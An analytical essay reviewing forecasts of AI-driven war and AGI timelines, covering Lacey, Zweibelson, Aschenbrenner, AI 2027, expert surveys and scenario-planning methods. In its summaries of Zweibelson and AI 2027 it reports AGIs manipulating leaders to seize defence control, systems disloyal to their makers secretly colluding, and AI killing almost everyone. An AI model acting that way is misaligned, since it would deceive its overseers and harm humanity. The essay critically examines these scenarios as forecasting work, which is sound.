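Readers who treat a scenario as a forecast can overestimate its probability, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and asked others how likely it was that the Soviets would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although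 a suspension following an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening as written.

### Too fast for people

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026), a professor at the Marine Corps War College, assumes some features of future war and forecasts others. He predicts that AI will run at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even has them supervise, will lose. He concludes that officers will have to understand war more deeply than ever.

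In Lacey's scenario, software agents defend their own side's networks and attack the enemy's within seconds. Thousands of swarms follow, each with thousands of drones. Some drones are there only to report what shot them down. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 drones against the first of its ten targets, an agent can reassign the remaining drones, and agents with more authority can bring in forces from another region or abandon an operation. The system also reprograms itself as it fights, and by the end of the first day it might be ten times better at war than it was that morning.

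The most important assumption here is that any pause for a person to decide does more harm than the person's judgement does good. That seems right for a battle between computer networks or for a gun shooting at a diving drone, but drones first have to fly to the battle. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a drone travelling at 200 kilometres an hour needs about 40 minutes to cross it. A commander who could not follow the fighting might still have time to decide whether to send the next wave.

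Material limits also make these numbers hard to reach. At 50,000 drones a year, the US Army would need forty years to buy two million, which is fewer than Lacey imagines. He answers that American industry could make hundreds of millions once it was geared for war, since Ukraine makes eight million a year with a far smaller economy. Scharre's figure for Ukraine is half that. Lacey may be right about eventual output, but a country that wants those drones for the opening battle has to build them before the war.

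In his account, people keep two jobs. They decide whether to start a war, though the machines can defend the country without waiting for permission. They also write the "commander's intent", a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages that guides every later decision. They give no more orders once the war begins. Officers need a deeper education because they have to think of everything in advance, including the moral limits that earlier plans could leave to a human commander's conscience.

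But Lacey defines AGI as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people, so it should also write war plans at least as well as officers do. Officers would then need their education mainly to judge whether the plan serves the government's aims. A single order for the whole war also doesn't allow for a government changing its mind. If Payne is right that people often discover what they want only during the fighting, Lacey's system could keep pursuing an aim its own side has abandoned.

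Lacey thinks some wars could continue after the machines' battle. The loser might refuse to accept defeat, both sides might run out of drones and missiles, or the AI might fail in situations unlike its training. Soldiers would then have to take and hold ground, as they did in Korea after many Americans had assumed that the atomic bomb made this unnecessary. He therefore predicts that wars will begin in a completely new way but end much as they have in the past. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned weapons, quotes Jon Lindsay's earlier complaint that studies of future war usually put autonomous machines into familiar wars. Lacey's campaign of strikes followed by infantry fits that description fairly well.

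His timing depends on AI that improves itself without human help, first over days and then over minutes. He adds that even if such AI never arrives, an AGI built specifically for war is inevitable and "may arrive before Christmas". He gives no probability for that date, so this part of his forecast can't be refuted or scored for accuracy.

### Two machines at war

Zweibelson (2026) argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that existing military theory will fail altogether. He opens with a story in which the United States and then China reach AGI by 2027 and prosper enormously for several years. The American AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can protect them from its Chinese counterpart, and on 27 May 2030 it takes over all American defence. The Chinese AGI attacks within 12 hours. The two AGIs destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, without directly harming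 people. Humanity is left overnight with the technology of the seventeenth century, and neither country is sure who won.

In what Zweibelson calls phantasmal war, the attacker breaks a society's shared sense of what is real instead of defeating its army, using forged news, financial collapse and cyberattacks that nobody can trace. Zweibelson also borrows from the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who used "eschatological" for theories in which history leads to one final war. Zweibelson's "techno-eschatology" applies the idea to AGI, which might fight that final war.

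Older theory explains the behavior of the machines in Zweibelson's story quite well. The Chinese AGI attacks because its rival has suddenly become much more dangerous, as the declining state did in the bargaining example. But the theory doesn't explain why two minds so much cleverer than ours would choose a war that destroys them both. Zweibelson relies on the idea that a superintelligence will not tolerate a rival. If the two could inspect each other's code or make their promises binding in some other way, the same starting point could lead to a settlement.

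He also claims that people might lose such a war without ever noticing. This is hard to test, because a quiet year would look the same whether the danger was imaginary or the machines had already won. In another of his stories, however, somebody does notice. China threatens to invade Taiwan, and almost overnight 80% of Taiwanese no longer want to resist. The other 20% are mainly people who rarely use computers or certain social media, so comparing the two groups would give an investigator good evidence of an attack. This scenario is more useful than the theory around it because it suggests something Taiwan could measure before a crisis.

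### From a research lead to a military one

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* gives a more explicit argument for military dominance. He expected the computing power used in training to grow about threefold a year and better algorithms to add a similar gain, together multiplying "effective" computing power by roughly ten each year. Over four years, that is a factor of 10,000, about the same as the jump from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, to GPT-4. He therefore thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

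In Aschenbrenner's scenario, companies would run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million AI researchers, which might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year. The resulting superintelligence would develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. As evidence that a technological lead wins wars, he cites the Gulf War, in which he says the coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years.

This argument requires AI to speed up technology a great deal. If a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months behind, then at the usual pace the leader is ahead by half a year's worth of technology. If technology advances ten times as fast, as in the "century in a decade" argument, the same six months amount to a five-year lead. A 25-year lead would require technology to advance 50 times as fast, in weapons as well as software, and the leader would have to get those weapons into service before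 the rival caught up. If Stephen Biddle was right about the role of Iraqi mistakes, even a 25-year lead might not be enough to defeat a competent enemy as easily as the coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

*AI 2027* (2025) turns a similar argument into a month-by-month story. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier used the Spanish conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. China steals one of its models but stays behind, and both governments fear that the other's superintelligence could undermine their nuclear deterrents. In one of the story's two endings, the Americans slow down and regain control of their AI. In the other, they keep racing, and the American and Chinese systems, neither of which is loyal to its makers, secretly agree to share control of the future. The systems kill almost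 everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

Zweibelson's story and *AI 2027* both begin with two rival superintelligences. The machines destroy each other in Zweibelson's story but make a deal in *AI 2027*, which assumes that they can build a successor they both trust. So whether states with superintelligence go to war depends on whether the machines can solve the commitment problem. A bargain between the machines could be worse for people than a failure to agree.

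Kokotajlo and his co-authors made unusually many checkable predictions about the early part of their scenario. They expected AI agents to score 85% on a well-known test of software repair by the middle of 2025, and the best systems scored about 75% that summer. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace from the start of 2025, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029.

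Lacey calls the timelines of *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* "remarkably accurate", which is too generous to *AI 2027*. The group deserves credit for grading itself in public, and being two-thirds right about the speed of a technology is better than most forecasters manage. But its grades cover software tests and company revenues, and even perfect grades on those wouldn't show whether a lead in AI research would give a government military dominance. Most of the grades also predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic from October 2025, so progress since then may have been closer to the *AI 2027* scenario.

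The title also caused some confusion. The authors chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecast still gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving later.

### When do experts expect AGI?

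Lacey reports that Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expect AGI in 2026 or early 2027, OpenAI's Sam Altman before 2030, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in 2029 or 2030. To be safe, Lacey doubles the longest of these timelines and gets 2035. But everyone on his list runs a company that builds AI, so doubling their longest timeline does not make the estimate cautious. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the top laboratories think even superintelligence could be three to five years away, if models keep improving predictably with size.

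People outside the companies give a much wider range of dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median date for AGI of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from forecasters with excellent records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their two medians together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

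Much of this spread comes from differing definitions. Metaculus counts a system as weakly general if it can pass a short list of tests, including a university entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. Its stricter question also requires robotic skill, including assembling a complicated model car. The institute's threshold is AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. RAND Europe (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at "most economically useful cognitive work". A system could meet that standard and still be worse than a good colonel at planning a campaign.

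Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since people answering the same question also differ by decades. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, though not necessarily as far as 2030, because benchmarks leave out much of what a professional does.

A defence ministry can't tell from any of these dates when AI will command an army. Lacey's war requires an AGI that improves itself, a government willing to give it control, and a force of machines for it to command. If AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, and each of those three conditions had an even chance of being met by then given the ones before it, the probability that his war would be possible by 2035 would be 7.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone can be confident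 that AGI will arrive by a given date without being confident that it will be running wars by then.

### The record of predicted wars

Lawrence Freedman's *The Future of War* (2017) surveys about 150 years of attempts to imagine the next war. Many writers expected a surprise attack that would quickly decide the war. In *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), a short story by the British army engineer George Chesney, German invaders conquer Britain in days because its army is unprepared. Chesney wanted army reform, and like many later authors he described a future he hoped his readers would prevent. In 1937 British planners expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war with Germany, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War.

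Freedman finds that forecasters of war thought hard about the opening attack and much less about what would happen if the victim kept fighting. New technology is most impressive at the start, before the enemy has adapted, found allies or begun a guerrilla war. His survey therefore supports the view that counteraction and political purpose matter in war. It also gives strong reason to doubt Lacey's prediction that whoever wins the opening battle will have won the decisive one, though Lacey allows that the loser may refuse to give in. Forecasters also missed wars that needed no new technology. In the last years of the Cold War, few expected civil wars to take up so much of the following decade.

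Lacey could answer by citing Jan Bloch, a banker from Russian-ruled Poland. In the 1890s Bloch published six volumes predicting that modern rifles and artillery would force armies into trenches and cause terrible slaughter. Many soldiers dismissed him, but he was largely right about the trenches. He based his predictions on firepower data and recent wars, including the Russian attacks on Turkish trenches at Plevna in 1877, so his success is a reason to study recent wars closely. It doesn't make the next forecaster credible, because many others have been wrong.

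Still, Freedman's survey can't rule out a real break. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before Hiroshima. None of the earlier technologies could plan a campaign or change its methods in response to the enemy. If writers' forecasts failed because they forgot that people adapt, an AI that adapts faster than people would weaken the lesson of those failures. The failed forecasts are good evidence about the first of the three stages but much weaker evidence about the third.

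Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will not bring such a break soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They argue that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that organisations change how they work more slowly still. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people became powerful by building tools and institutions and can use AI to build more.

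One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that AI has since caught up with experts on accuracy. A clear lead over the best human teams would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and against the view that chance severely limits how well a machine can foresee a war.

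Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say has its own dynamics and involves classified capabilities. This is a serious gap for anyone using the essay to argue for continuity in war. Civilian regulators slow down dangerous products, but a government at war may remove the regulators. Ukraine adopted cheap drones within a few years because it was fighting for survival. But armies in peacetime are often slower than companies, and their delays would fit the essay's argument.

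Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. They then wrote an article with several *AI 2027* authors on what the two groups had in common. Both groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody develops much stronger AGI, and that such an AGI, if developed and deployed soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody should yet let AI make the most important decisions or control critical systems. The two groups therefore disagree less about what superintelligence would do than about whether it is coming soon, and evidence over the next few years could settle part of their dispute.

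### Planning for several futures

Governments have to plan for AGI before experts agree about it. In a study for CNAS, Jacob Stokes therefore assumes that AGI is built and asks how it could change the balance of power between the United States and China (CNAS 2026). He lists five ways: AGI could raise economic growth, give a state influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape control, or disrupt politics at home. Only one of these is directly military, and a state could gain from one while losing from another. For example, if AGI gave a country better weapons but caused mass unemployment, its government might be too weak to use them.

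In the CNAS study, Stokes recommends that the United States rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops AGI first. The second recommendation assumes that counteraction would still be possible, because theft would help only if the United States could catch up before China turned its AGI into an unbeatable advantage.

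*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the law student Tal Feldman, describes eight possible worlds rather than assuming one future. The worlds combine two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the lead.

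In their World One, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. The United States might then need something like a new Manhattan Project, along with the strictest export controls it could enforce. In World Seven, AI progress levels off, copying is easy and China is racing. Secrecy is of little use, and export controls could backfire by slowing the spread of American systems abroad. In World Eight, copying is easy, and there is neither superintelligence nor a race. This resembles the arrival of many older technologies, so a strategist could rely heavily on history.

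Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others. They prefer policies that work in several worlds or are easy to reverse. If superintelligence had a 20% chance and the other two conditions for World One, the most dangerous world, each had a 50% chance, World One would have a 5% chance (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), assuming the three were independent. But they are connected, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge, because China would probably start racing if superintelligence looked close. If that made a race 90% likely, the chance of World One would rise to 9%, and a planner who assumed independence would underestimate it by almost half.

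All eight worlds assume that states remain in charge and that success means American advantage. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that a later version might ask whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous. That could be the most important question for the history of war, because it distinguishes AI that serves a state from AI with goals of its own.

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials and experts, none of whom claimed to know what would happen. They then listed the technical questions whose answers would help most, without predicting any dates. The questions concern how AI might change deterrence, the resources that make a country powerful, and governments' ability to understand their rivals. One is whether ten times as much AI computing power would let a country make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. Another is whether AI could work out secrets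 from public information.

They also show how smooth technical progress could produce a sudden military advantage. In many operations, a move looks good at first and turns out badly only several decisions later. Suppose a commander's supply plan leads to disaster at the tenth step. An AI that looks anywhere from five to nine steps ahead will recommend the plan, but one that looks ten steps ahead will reject it. A side that sees further can also set such traps deliberately. A planner who watched only average performance might miss this sudden change. However, real enemies do not follow fixed sequences, so looking further ahead may help less in war than in chess.

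OpenAI stands to benefit from a paper that tells governments to rely on AI companies for information, but the paper's list of unknowns is still useful. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that such wide uncertainty is itself a strategic risk. One retired general consulted for the paper said leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

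Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, treats that uncertainty as a reason for rivals to cooperate. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that no competitor can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or how a battle would go with adaptive AI on both sides, so a race for dominance is a gamble for everyone. He thinks it would be unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now, so he wants them to prepare plans for changing course later, with AI helping both sides build and verify defensive systems on a huge scale. As the risks grew, governments that had rejected the idea might come to see it as the safest option.

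Drexler's plan depends on both sides staying unsure for long enough. He admits that if one power became confident of victory, its rival might see a threat to its existence and attack. Both sides would also have to interpret the same uncertainty in compatible ways. He warns in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that they may not, because one country's reasonable hedge can look like aggression to another. Washington, for example, might regard Stokes's proposal to practise stopping a Chinese AGI project as prudent preparation, while Beijing might see it as a rehearsal for an attack.

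Frelinger and Mueller's advice depends less on diplomacy between the two sides. They would put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many options open as possible. A government could build the resilience they recommend without first deciding which of the eight scenarios it faces. This advice also has a cost, because money spent on resilience against every future can't be spent preparing for the most likely one.

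Playing through several futures seems to make people less sure how AI will develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes players who began the game Intelligence Rising with some confidence about AI's development and came to appreciate how uncertain it was. The people running the game say the same happened to them. This is probably healthy, but a game with many possible endings would make players less certain even if the real future were fairly predictable.

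### Early signs

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Tetlock had earlier found that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance about five years ahead, but that skilled forecasters could do well on narrow questions over shorter periods. Scenario planners look much further ahead but don't say how likely their scenarios are. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggest identifying early signs that the world is heading towards each scenario. Forecasters then give probabilities for a cluster of those signs and are scored once the outcomes are known.

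Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that AI accelerates towards superintelligence and a 70% chance that it levels off. It chooses a sign that it thinks has a 60% chance of appearing within a year if AI accelerates and a 20% chance if it levels off. It should then forecast a 32% chance that the sign appears (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2). If the sign does appear, the chance of acceleration rises to about 56% (0.18/0.32). The government can also learn from other people's forecasts before the year is over. If forecasters with good records give the sign a 50% chance, and the government trusts its own 60% and 20% estimates, their forecast implies a 75% chance of acceleration.

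Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch the pace of AI progress, how quickly rivals copy new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment. Scoblic and Tetlock would turn these into questions with deadlines. One question about copying could be whether a Chinese company will match a particular American model on agreed tests within six months. For Lacey's scenario, the questions would need to be about armies, such as whether a major military will let software redirect units during an exercise without waiting for an officer.

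A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in the other. If it had a 60% chance of appearing in the accelerating world and 55% in the other, seeing it would raise the government's estimate that it is in the accelerating world from 30% to only 32%. Many obvious signs have this weakness, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to look fairly normal until much stronger systems exist, and *AI 2027* does too. They differ more over whether automated research will speed up AI despite the limits set by experiments and computing power, so evidence about that would be more useful. Military signs are harder to find in time, because an army ready to let AI command its forces would have good reason to hide it.
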